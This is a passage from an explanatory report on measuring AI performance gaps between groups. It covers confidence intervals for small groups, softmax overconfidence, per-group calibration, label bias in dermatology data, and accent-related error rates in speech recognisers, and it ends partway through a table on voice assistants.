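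An auditor can instead estimate group membership. One common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates a person's race from their surname and where they live. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) reports that a settlement between the US government and Meta over housing advertisements specified a version of this method for measuring disparities.

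Estimated group labels can make a gap in error rates look smaller, especially when the group is small. Suppose the labels are right for 95% of people in each group, and group B makes up 5% of the population. Among 10,000 people, 475 of the 500 members of B get the correct label, but 475 of the 9,500 others are also labelled B. Half of the people labelled B therefore belong to the majority. If the model's true error rates are 9% for the majority and 20% for B, and labelling mistakes are unrelated to the model's errors, B's measured rate is the average of the two, 14.5%. The apparent gap is about 5.5 points instead of 11.

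### Groups too small to measure

Even with correct labels, a test set may contain too few members of a group. If a model makes errors on 20 of 50 people from group B, its measured error rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 27.6% to 53.8%. This is the Wilson interval, whose limits are

[p + z² / (2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n + z² / (4n²))] / (1 + z² / n)

with p = 0.4, n = 50 and z = 1.96. With 2,000 errors in 5,000 cases, the interval around the same 40% would run only from 38.7% to 41.4%. If the error rate for everyone else were 30%, the larger sample would clearly show that B was worse off, but the sample of 50 would not. In the example at the start of this section, B's error rate doubled from 10% to 20%. In a test set with 50 members of B, that is a rise from 5 errors to 10, which is not statistically significant.

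A simpler and more familiar formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p) / n), gives nearly the same interval as the Wilson method for 20 errors in 50 cases, but it can fail badly in smaller samples. If a model makes no errors in 10 cases, the simple formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 27.8%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this simple type of error bar for test sets with fewer than a few hundred examples.

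Feeney and colleagues tested a published model that detects narrowing of a heart valve. The three standard test sets contained 5, 4 and 4 scans from Black patients, and the model's accuracy on them, averaged over the grades of disease, was 33%, 83% and 67%. The confidence interval ran from 0% to 100%, compared with 63% to 84% for white patients, who had at least 100 scans in each set. There were too few scans from Black patients to tell whether the model works worse for them or equally well.

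Large data sets do not always solve the problem, because the groups may be narrow. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) used more than 250,000 critical-care admissions to look for patient groups in which disagreement between two models might matter most. One group, defined by both age and heart diagnosis, had a high estimate but was too small for a firm conclusion.

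Measuring errors for narrow groups can reveal gaps that broader groups hide. Suppose a system is tested on four groups of equal size, and its error rates are 5% for white men, 15% for white women, 15% for Black men and 5% for Black women. The rate is then 10% for men, for women, for white people and for Black people, so separate reports on sex and race would show no gap.

However, checking many narrow groups produces false alarms. If twelve groups of 50 people all have a true error rate of 20%, the highest measured rate will typically be about 29%. Tomar saw this effect in models trained on American census survey data. Changing only the audit's random seed, which also changed the sampled records, often changed which combination of race and sex came out worst off.

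One remedy is to require stronger evidence when making many comparisons. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each patient group with all other patients and applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the threshold for each is 0.25%. The correction reduces false alarms but makes a real gap in a small group even harder to confirm.

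### What companies disclose about known gaps

Companies may say little publicly about a gap, even after researchers have measured it. American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared companies' filings with public records of harm from AI. They sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types, mostly using language models, and checked samples against a human coder. In half of the 1,901 incidents for which they could compare filings from before and after, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next regular filing.

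In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues measured a racial gap in the accuracy of speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Before their study appeared, Microsoft had warned investors that data sets might be insufficient or contain biased information. The other four companies had mentioned no harm from AI in their annual reports (Alphabet's, in Google's case). In their next quarterly reports, in April and May 2020, none of the five mentioned that a system might work less well for some groups.

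This result depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. They classified Microsoft's warning as one about discrimination, which they treated as separate from unequal performance. They also tried a broader classification with seven categories, under which the warning would have matched the incident. A company that leaves a risk out of its filing has not necessarily broken the law or failed to act on the problem, since it may have judged the risk unimportant to investors.

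Disclosure has since become more common. Among incidents in which discriminatory or toxic output caused non-economic harm to a group or society, the share with no matching disclosure fell from 85% before 2024 to 3% since. But much of the new wording is general. Allmendinger and colleagues found that only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its risk disclosures with details specific to the incident.

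## Why a model's confidence often gives no warning

Many models choose from a fixed list of answers, such as a set of diagnoses. The model first computes a raw score for each answer, which can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. With K possible answers,

confidence in answer k = e^(score k) / (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + … + e^(score K))

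where e is about 2.718. The model gives the answer with the highest probability, and that probability is its stated confidence. A speech recogniser applies the same formula to its list of possible next words or word fragments.

Suppose a skin model can choose between a mole, melanoma and eczema:

| Raw scores | Mole | Melanoma | Eczema |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| −6, −9, −10 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
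| 8, 2, 0 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

Every score in the second row is 10 lower than in the first, but the probabilities are the same because they depend only on the differences between scores. If a photograph matched all three conditions poorly and its scores all fell by the same amount, the stated confidence would not change. The probabilities also have to add up to 1, so a photograph of a condition that is not on the list, or of a chair, still gets one of the three diagnoses. Softmax compares the listed answers with each other and does not measure how many similar photographs the training data contained.

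The third row doubles the scores in the first, which raises the confidence. Training encourages this because moving the scores further apart keeps lowering the loss on examples that the model already gets right. The usual loss is −ln(confidence in the correct label), which is 0.066 at 93.6% confidence and 0.003 at 99.7%. *Empirical Validation of Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Skin Lesions Classification* (Fayyad, Alijani and Najjaran, 2023) notes that this loss tends to produce overconfident predictions, and that softmax gives a single estimate of each probability without properly indicating how uncertain it is.

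### Confidence far from the training data

One might expect the scores to move closer together when an input is unlike anything in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in a very common family of networks the opposite eventually happens. These networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every raw score follows a straight line. The proof has four steps:

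1. Take almost any input and multiply all its numbers by a factor that keeps growing.
2. Because there are finitely many regions, and each is convex, the input eventually enters one region and stays there.
3. Inside that region, each score changes at a constant rate as the factor grows. Unless two answers have exactly the same rate, one score moves steadily further above the others.
4. Softmax depends on the gaps between scores, so the confidence approaches 100%.

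With two possible answers, a gap of 2 between the scores gives a confidence of 88%, a gap of 5 gives 99.3% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant, which makes confidence rise more slowly, but it still approaches 100% as the gap grows.

The theorem does not directly apply to photographs, because pixels have a maximum brightness and cannot be scaled up forever. Hein and colleagues therefore measured confidence on ordinary images too. A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 94.9% on new photographs from the same collection and got 91% of them right. Its average confidence was 80.0% on photographs of house numbers and 82.5% on smoothed random noise, neither of which belongs to any of the ten classes. This drop in confidence was only slightly useful for detecting unfamiliar images, since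 a threshold low enough to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers. A network for handwritten digits did better with the same kind of threshold, rejecting practically all the noise but accepting 37% of handwritten letters.

The researchers then trained networks to give low confidence on noise. This cut the average confidence on house numbers from 80.0% to 26.3% without raising the error rate on the original task. On photographs of other objects and animals, which look more like the training images, average confidence stayed at 76.4%.

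That last result is probably the most relevant to underrepresented groups. A photograph of eczema on dark skin has far more in common with one of eczema on light skin than with random noise, and an unfamiliar accent is still speech. The theorem shows that high confidence does not prove that an input is familiar, but experiments are needed to find out how confident a model will be about inputs this close to its training data.

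### Doubt from noise and doubt from lack of data

Suppose a model gives two lesions the same 60% probability of cancer. It learned the first figure from 10,000 similar lesions, of which 6,000 were cancers, and the second from only five, of which three were cancers. Using the Wilson formula given earlier, the 95% interval for the true rate is 59% to 61% in the first case and 23% to 88% in the second, but the model's stated probability doesn't show this difference.

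Researchers call the doubt in the first case aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the examples themselves. Collecting more photographs of the same kind will not remove it. The second case also has a lot of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is a standard introduction to the distinction, which resembles the split between noise and variance that Chen and colleagues used to analyse gaps between groups.

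To estimate epistemic uncertainty, developers compare several predictions for the same input. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout uses one network but repeats the prediction with different units randomly switched off. If the predictions differ widely, the training data did not settle the answer. A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no question with probability p is

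H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the average prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the part from noise, and the remainder is the part from lack of data. Two invented lesions, each assessed by four networks, show the difference:

| Probability of cancer from each network | Average | Total uncertainty | From noise | From lack of data |
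|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 95%, 95%, 5%, 5% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

In principle, epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what a model has learned, should warn that training data is scarce. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) reports that it fell as the training set grew and rose considerably on images unlike those in the set, while aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, stayed roughly constant. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty vanishes with unlimited data, provided that the model can represent the true pattern and training finds it.

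In practice, the estimate of how much uncertainty comes from lack of data depends heavily on the method. Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*, applied several methods to the same test set of about 5,920 skin lesion images. The share of total uncertainty attributed to lack of data was 39% with Monte Carlo dropout, 16% with a deep ensemble, 3% with a variant of dropout and practically zero with a fourth method, so these estimates cannot all be right.

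Epistemic uncertainty is also narrower than everyday doubt. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), the term usually means uncertainty about the model's internal numbers after training. It does not include the possibility that the labels are wrong.

### Calibration overall and by group

If a model is calibrated, 90% of the answers that it gives with 90% confidence are right. Calibration can hold on average and fail for a group. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, 950 about members of group A and 50 about members of group B:

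| | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 950 | 874 | 92% | −2 points |
| Group B | 50 | 26 | 52% | +38 points |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 0 |

The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its answers about group B are barely more accurate than coin flips. It is slightly underconfident about group A and very overconfident about group B, and these errors cancel in the average because it gives 19 times as many answers about A.

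The most widely used measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90% and 90% to 100%, and computes

ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|

In the table, the ECE is 0 for everyone, 0.02 for group A and 0.38 for group B.

Real models show weaker versions of this pattern. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) compares a model's average confidence with its accuracy in groups defined by ethnicity and education. The model was overconfident by 1.7 percentage points for the best-calibrated group and by 11.6 for Hispanic people with college degrees. In nine of the groups, its confidence hardly changed with its accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 48.2% to 54.8%, while average confidence ranged only from 56.0% to 58.2%. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping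 Loss Perspective* (2024) found that a language model with a fairly low overall calibration error was badly calibrated on the birth dates of little-known people and people of Asian nationalities.

Being well calibrated for each group is different from being equally accurate for each. *Uncertainty-based Fairness Measures* (2023) shows that a model can be equally accurate for two groups but more uncertain about one, or equally uncertain about both but less accurate for one. Even a well-calibrated model may not give a useful warning. A model that gives every answer 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong.

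### Small samples that look like bad calibration

The ECE uses absolute values, so chance errors in different bins cannot cancel out, and these errors are larger in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers at 90% confidence, it will often get eight or ten right instead of nine, and its accuracy will differ from 90% by an average of about 7 percentage points. With 1,000 answers, the average difference is about 0.8 points. A small group will therefore tend to have a higher ECE than a large one even if the model is equally well calibrated for both.

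In *Towards Unraveling Calibration Biases in Medical Image Analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) trained a network to separate malignant from benign skin conditions, using a Brazilian collection of 2,298 photographs. Skin type was recorded for 1,494 of them, with about 20 times as many cases on light skin as on dark, which implies only about 70 photographs of dark skin. Over 25 runs with different splits of the data, the model separated malignant from benign cases about equally well in both groups, but several measures of how well its confidence matched its accuracy were significantly worse for dark skin. When the researchers drew random samples of light skin as small as the dark-skin samples, the significant differences disappeared.

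A real difference is also harder to detect in smaller samples, so this step alone could not establish the cause. Ricci Lara and colleagues therefore created a million artificial cases with known probabilities. For a perfectly calibrated model, expected calibration error (ECE) was significantly higher on a tenth of the test data than on all of it. This difference shrank as they made the model's calibration worse. Measures based on the average loss before and after recalibration depended much less on sample size.

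The study shows that the apparent gap was not evidence of worse calibration on dark skin, but its sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference. Sample size cannot explain every gap. In the example with groups A and B, a calibrated model's result for B would differ from 90% by about 3 points on average through chance alone, and the actual difference was 38 points.

Other studies on skin images do not consistently find worse calibration on dark skin. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) grouped patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, a scale of how skin reacts to sun that serves as a rough measure of skin tone, from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). After training on balanced data, calibration was worst on the lightest skin, with an ECE of 0.21 for types I and II, compared with 0.16 for III and IV and 0.13 for V and VI.

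Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking for Skin Cancer*, examined the winning model from a 2020 melanoma detection contest. They trained additional models to predict where its stated risk was too high or too low. The winning model was miscalibrated and tended to overestimate risk on the contest images, and age was the patient characteristic most closely linked to its errors. Their test checks for any deviation from perfect calibration, however small, so it does not show how serious the errors were. It also could not establish whether the model was miscalibrated for dark skin, because only 22 of the 603 lesions with a recorded skin type were type IV, three of them melanomas, and none were type V or VI.

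The number of different people in the test set also matters, as it does for speech recordings. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) used a corrected version of ECE to look for calibration gaps between demographic groups in a deepfake detector, and reported a null result. Its test set contained many video frames but only 70 people, so it estimated the margin of error by resampling by person rather than by frame. In *Uncertainty-quantified Pulse Signal Recovery from Facial Video using Regularized Stochastic Interpolants* (2026), which estimated people's pulse from video of their faces, most measures of uncertainty were worse for darker skin, but the calibration error was at most 0.10 for every group tested.

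### Whether models give scarce groups more doubt

Some methods do detect when a group is scarce in the training data. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks to predict whether people had high incomes from American census survey data. Women with high incomes were the scarcest group. The researchers repeated each prediction 1,000 times, using Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian network, which treats its internal numbers as probability distributions. With both methods, the smaller a group's share of the data, the more uncertain the predictions for it were. When training continued after overall accuracy had levelled off, predictions also changed for almost twice as large a share of high-earning women as of any other group.

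This is good evidence that scarcity can leave a visible trace, but its practical value is limited because Ganesh and colleagues defined the groups by both sex and the correct answer. Someone using the model would see that some predictions were less stable, but would not know which women had high incomes, since that is what the model is supposed to predict.

The pattern did not appear clearly in mammograms. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, trained a network to rate breast density, using images from 21,729 patients, and found no significant relationship between uncertainty and race. The network agreed with radiologists less for Hispanic patients, who made up 3.7% of the data, than for white patients (0.573 against 0.647, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Uncertainty measured as one minus the softmax confidence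 was almost identical for Hispanic and white patients (0.285 and 0.287), but the variance between repeated dropout predictions was somewhat higher for Hispanic patients (0.0043 against 0.0035). The variance may therefore have reflected a weakness that the softmax confidence did not.

Trying to close a gap between groups can also damage this signal. *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (Mehta, Shui and Arbel, 2023) reports a test on skin lesions. The ordinary model made more errors for one of two age groups, but its uncertainty was usually higher on those errors. Training on equal numbers from both groups narrowed the overall accuracy gap, but accuracy fell in both groups and the gap widened among the least uncertain answers. The balanced training set was about a quarter smaller, which may explain part of the loss of accuracy.

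The comparison by Koole and colleagues, from August 2026, covers more methods and more varied images of skin. They pooled 92,092 images from 18 sources and tested five ways of measuring uncertainty alongside plain softmax. The methods were most uncertain about largely the same images. Uncertainty gave a useful warning in two cases. All five methods were more uncertain about 3,289 lesions that the original sources could not classify as benign or malignant. For the deep ensemble, average entropy was 0.392 on these lesions and 0.160 on the ordinary test set. The models were also most uncertain and least accurate on one hospital's photographs, which had an unusual white background.

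The uncertainty estimates failed on the images that misled nearly every model. For each method, the researchers counted how many of the other four got an image wrong. Average uncertainty rose with this count but dropped when all four were wrong, which was also when overconfidence peaked. A clinic that withheld only uncertain answers would let many of these errors through. The researchers also noticed that clinicians had placed a measurement marker beside nearly all the benign lesions with very low uncertainty. The models seem to have associated the marker with harmless lesions, although clinicians usually measure lesions that concern them. The researchers did not test this observation.

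The models were less uncertain about darker skin than lighter skin, but Koole and colleagues reject this as evidence that they worked better on it. The test set had at least 100 images of each Fitzpatrick type, and about 30% of all its images were malignant, but it had only three to six malignant images for each of types IV and V and practically none for type VI. Clearly benign lesions had the lowest uncertainty, so a group with hardly any cancers will have low uncertainty regardless of what the models have learned about its skin. This is the mismatch of cases described earlier, affecting confidence instead of accuracy. A fairer comparison would separate benign from malignant lesions in every group, but there were too few cancers on darker skin to show whether the models would be uncertain when they missed one.

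### Redness missing from the labels

In an October 2026 audit, *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues tested what happens when the labels themselves may be wrong. They examined SkinCon, a set of 3,230 photographs of skin disease in which dermatologists marked 48 clinical signs as present or absent. One sign is erythema, or redness, which is harder to see on dark skin because the surrounding pigment often masks it. Removing near-duplicates left 2,217 photographs, of which 1,176 showed light skin (types I and II) and 242 showed dark skin (types V and VI).

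Diseases differ in how often they cause redness, and they were not equally common in the two groups. The researchers therefore compared photographs of the same disease, using a logistic regression:

ln(odds that the sign is marked present) = a separate constant for each disease + β × (1 for dark skin, 0 for light)

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and e^β is the odds ratio between dark and light skin. For redness it was 0.17, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.23. At that ratio, if annotators marked redness in half of the light-skin photographs of some disease, they marked it in about 15% of the dark-skin ones. The ratio was similar, at 0.14, with a second set of skin type labels. Two other signs that involve colour had higher odds of being marked on dark skin, with ratios of 6.2 for unusually dark patches and 4.5 for unusually light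 ones. There was no clear difference for raised bumps and scaling, which do not depend on colour.

They then trained a network to predict the signs and applied it to photographs it had not seen. Its predictions had an odds ratio of 0.25 for redness. The researchers never gave the network the patient's skin type, so it must have picked up the pattern from the images, possibly from skin colour itself. When they converted its probabilities into yes-or-no answers, the odds ratio was 0.17, the same as in the labels.

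The researchers then tested whether the network was more uncertain where labels were missing. To identify likely omissions, they used SkinCAP, a separate set of descriptions of the photographs that dermatologists had checked. They searched the descriptions for words such as "red" and "violaceous" (purplish, as redness often appears on dark skin). Of 643 photographs that SkinCon marked as having no redness, 188 had a description that mentioned it.

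Each method's score is its AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen likely omission ranks above a randomly chosen other photograph. A score of 0.5 is no better than random ranking, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | All skin types | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often SkinCon marks redness in that disease | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| The network's own uncertainty | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
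| How well predictions matched the label during training | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Probability given to the label by a network not trained on the photograph | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The network's uncertainty was no better than chance. All three methods based on the network did worse than a simple rule that did not use the photograph, including on light skin, so the failure was not confined to one group. The results for dark skin come from only 121 photographs.

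The formula for the network's uncertainty helps to explain its failure:

u = 2 / (a + b)

Here a and b represent evidence for and against the sign, and each starts at 1. With 18 units of evidence for redness and none against, a is 19, b is 1 and u is 0.1. With nine units on each side, a and b are both 10 and u is again 0.1. The measure depends only on the total amount of evidence, so it cannot show when the evidence contradicts the label. Uncertainty of this kind should also shrink as the training set grows, but *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) found that it stays almost constant. A different measure might have scored better than 0.48.

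The other two methods look for conflicts between the network's prediction and the label, but a network that has learned the annotators' omissions may repeat them. One of these methods can also flag labels as probably wrong. On dark skin, it flagged labels marking redness as present 3.0 to 4.3 times as often as on light skin, and labels marking it as absent only about half as often. An auditor who deleted the flagged labels would therefore mostly worsen the imbalance, by removing more of the scarce redness labels on dark skin.

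Li and colleagues acknowledge that they found a difference in labelling between groups but did not confirm image by image which labels were wrong. They tried to confirm the omissions with SkinCAP, but the result was inconclusive, with an odds ratio of 0.93 and an interval from 0.16 to 1.81, based on 109 photographs. The dermatologists who wrote the SkinCAP descriptions worked from the same photographs and may have missed the same redness. They may also have mentioned redness because they expected it in a disease, which would favour the disease-only rule. Some of the difference in pigmentation signs may be real, because inflammation more often leaves dark patches on darker skin. All the results come from one data set and one type of network. The finding that the network reproduced the labelling pattern is therefore firmer than the claim that its uncertainty estimates did not flag true errors.

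### Which failures confidence can reveal

A model's confidence is most useful for identifying ambiguous cases, where similar inputs in the training data had different labels. It can also reveal that the model had few similar examples to learn from, especially when repeated predictions disagree, but the evidence from mammograms suggests that this signal is unreliable.

A model trained on two groups can be confidently wrong about the smaller one. In the earlier lending example, everyone in group A who scores between 0.3 and 0.5 defaults, and everyone in group B with the same score repays. Suppose group B makes up 5% of the data and the model sees only the score. It will learn that 95% of people in this range default, which is true of the two groups combined. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated overall, yet all its predictions for B in this range are wrong, each at 95% confidence. An ensemble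 would not help, because with enough data every network in it would learn the same 95%. If B made up 49% of the data, the confidence would be only 51%, and a user would see that the model was unsure. In this example, the smaller group B is, the less warning the user gets. Checking calibration separately for each group would expose the error, if the test set recorded group membership and included enough people from B.

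Even that check can miss label bias, as can a count of errors by group. If managers rated 50% of men and 30% of equally able women as suitable for a job, a model that gave those same probabilities would be perfectly calibrated to those ratings in both groups. Finding the error requires evidence independent of the labels, such as a biopsy of a skin lesion or a measure of job performance that does not depend on the managers' opinions.

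## Speech recognition: which speakers are misheard and why

Researchers can find a speech recognition system's errors without relying on its confidence, by comparing its output with a careful listener's transcript. Koenecke and colleagues used such transcripts in 2020 to test five commercial systems, which had an average word error rate of 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers. Those systems are long out of date, but the study is still the usual starting point because the researchers also looked for the cause of the gap.

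### The 2020 test of five commercial systems

The recordings came from linguists' interviews with 42 white speakers in two parts of California and 73 Black speakers in Washington, DC, Rochester in New York State, and Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina. The researchers selected 2,141 clips from each group, 19.8 hours in all, and matched the two sets by speakers' age and gender and by clip length.

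All five systems made more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers. Microsoft's was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%. The average error rate across the systems was 41% for Black men, 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. The error rate passed 50%, which could make a transcript useless, for 23% of the clips from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

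Error rates also rose with the use of African American English (AAE). A linguist counted the AAE features in 150 clips and divided the count by the number of words. In "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name", the linguist found five features in 13 words, a density of 0.38. Three were in pronunciation, such as dropping the last consonant of "at", and two were in grammar, such as "done changed". Average density was 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester, and the median error rates were 38%, 31% and 20%. Rochester's error rate was close to the 18% for white speakers in Sacramento, so the systems seem to have had trouble with the dialect rather than with Black speakers in general. However, only 13 speakers came from Rochester, and the Princeville interviews were on cassette tape from 2004, which may have made them harder to transcribe.

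### What the matched phrases showed

Speech recognisers of that period generally contained two models, either of which could have caused the gap. The acoustic model maps sound to speech units, such as vowels and consonants, and the language model estimates which words are likely to follow one another. From the sound alone, "caught" and "cot" may be almost equally likely, but the language model gives "caught" a higher probability before "the bus".

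Koenecke and colleagues first checked whether Black speakers used words missing from the systems' vocabularies. For Google's system, at least 98.7% of the words spoken by Black speakers and 98.6% of those spoken by white speakers appeared somewhere in its transcripts, so vocabulary was not the problem.

They then looked at word order and grammar. They could not examine the companies' language models, so they used three public ones, including OpenAI's GPT-2, and measured their perplexity:

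perplexity = e^(−average of ln P(next word given the words before it))

A model choosing among 50 equally likely words at every step has a perplexity of 50, and a lower figure means better prediction. GPT-2's perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' words and 55 for the white speakers'. It did much worse on some AAE phrases than on their standard equivalents, with a perplexity of 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". The researchers think the Black speakers' words were easier to predict overall partly because this group used fewer different words (5,651 against 6,280).

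The most direct test used 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", each spoken by both a Black person and a white person of the same gender and about the same age.

| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% |
| IBM | 21% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% |
| Google | 17% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% |

The averages were about 19% and 10%, a ratio of about 2. This ratio was slightly higher than in the full recordings, although the difference between the groups fell from 16 percentage points to about 10. Vocabulary and grammar cannot explain this gap, because the words were identical. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the acoustic models performed poorly on the pronunciation, rhythm or pitch of AAE.

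The test could not show why the acoustic models did so. Koenecke and colleagues think the likely cause is too little audio from Black speakers, but they had no access to the companies' training data. Faulty transcripts of AAE in that data could have had the same effect, as could training that improved accuracy for the majority of speakers at the expense of others. The matched phrases also came from the same interviews as the other clips, so differences in recording quality and regional accent remained. The researchers argue against a purely regional explanation, noting that error rates rose with the density of AAE features and that the two Californian sites had similar error rates despite being very different places.

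### Whether newer systems closed the gap

Developers have since trained speech recognisers on far more data, such as the 680,000 hours of recordings used for OpenAI's Whisper, and error rates have fallen for everyone. In the nine-model comparison by Ginjala and colleagues, a recent model had a much smaller difference in error rates between Black and white speakers than the 2020 systems, but a larger ratio between those rates. The recent model and the 2020 systems were tested on different recordings.

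In October 2026, Metzger and colleagues reported testing 16 systems on the same recordings, which came from eight data sets drawn from four collections of accented English. Developers including Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI had released the systems between October 2021 and November 2025. Most of the speakers had learned English as a second language, and one data set covered accents from Britain and Ireland. The data sets did not include AAE. None of the developers had used these data sets to evaluate their systems.

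For each data set, the researchers tracked the gap in word error rate (WER) between a standard accent, either American or southern British, and the accent with the highest average WER. Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points, between Irish and southern British speakers, to 26 points, between Vietnamese and American speakers reading from *The Little Prince*.

They then measured whether the gap shrank over time, using the rank correlation between a system's release date and its gap. A value of −1 would mean that every new system had a smaller gap than the one before. The correlation was statistically significant in only two data sets, at −0.75 for the British and Irish recordings and −0.60 for one set of second-language speakers reading aloud. But in the second-language set, the system that did best on Vietnamese accents still had a gap of 10 points. In the British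 and Irish set, the gap grew with each of the latest releases, and the gap for the newest system, Meta's Omnilingual, was back at the average for the whole period.

The other six results are weaker evidence than they may seem. With 16 systems, a correlation must be about 0.5 or stronger to be significant, so a moderate decline in the gap could have gone undetected. Four of the eight data sets also come from a single collection, and in the only set of unscripted speech, one recording by one of the researchers represents the standard accent. The study gives good reason to doubt that the gap closes reliably as models grow, but it does not establish that the gap failed to narrow on those six sets.

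Metzger and colleagues also measured setbacks, meaning cases in which a later system had a higher error rate than an earlier one:

mean setback = average of (later WER − earlier WER), over all pairs in which the later WER is higher

Suppose four systems, in order of release, have error rates of 20%, 30%, 10% and 25%. The later system is worse in three pairs, by 10, 5 and 15 points, so the mean setback is 10 points. The results for the eight data sets, in percentage points, were:

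| Data set | Accent with highest WER | Its mean setback | Standard accent's mean setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2-Arctic, read | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| L2-Arctic, unscripted | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Speech Accent Archive | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |
| OpenSLR83 (Britain and Ireland) | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| ALLSSTAR, *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| ALLSSTAR, Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
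| ALLSSTAR, hearing-test sentences 1 | Nkore | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| ALLSSTAR, hearing-test sentences 2 | Nkore | 14.1 | 2.7 |

The accents differed significantly in every data set except the Speech Accent Archive and OpenSLR83. A small mean setback does not imply good results. Vietnamese speakers reading *The Little Prince* had one of the smallest mean setbacks but also the largest average gap.

The largest single setback was 65 points, for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. This is the difference between the second version of Whisper's large model and MMS, which Meta released five months later. The two products had different aims, since Meta built MMS mainly to cover more than 1,000 languages. People who kept using Whisper did not experience this drop, but a company that switched to MMS could have harmed Nkore speakers without noticing.

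Metzger and colleagues attribute such setbacks to how developers test their systems. Even developers with another main goal, such as covering more languages, check that accuracy on standard benchmarks has not dropped too far. These benchmarks always include mainstream American English, often in several settings, so developers are likely to catch a loss of accuracy on it. The researchers counted 61 uses of a benchmark in the developers' technical reports, and only 12 involved a data set chosen with some attention to accents. The reports on four of the ten model families, including Omnilingual, used no such data set.

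An average score can hide errors on accented speech even when the benchmark includes it. Meta tested MMS on all the languages in Common Voice together, so errors on English accents could hardly have changed the score. This explanation of the setbacks is plausible, but Metzger and colleagues did not test whether developers who evaluate more accents produce systems with smaller gaps.

### Accents and voice assistants in 2026

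Some newer voice assistants answer speech with speech and give the user no transcript to check. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) audited two such models, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 and Google's gemini-3.1-flash-live. The September 2026 audit used only synthetic voices. A Google text-to-speech system read 120 short texts in 24 voices and four speaking styles. The voices covered every combination of two genders, three age bands and four accents. Each model received all 11,520 recordings and answered a comprehension question about each text.

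| Accent of the synthetic voice | gpt-realtime-2, correct answers | gemini-3.1-flash-live, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% | 94.6% |
| Indian | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
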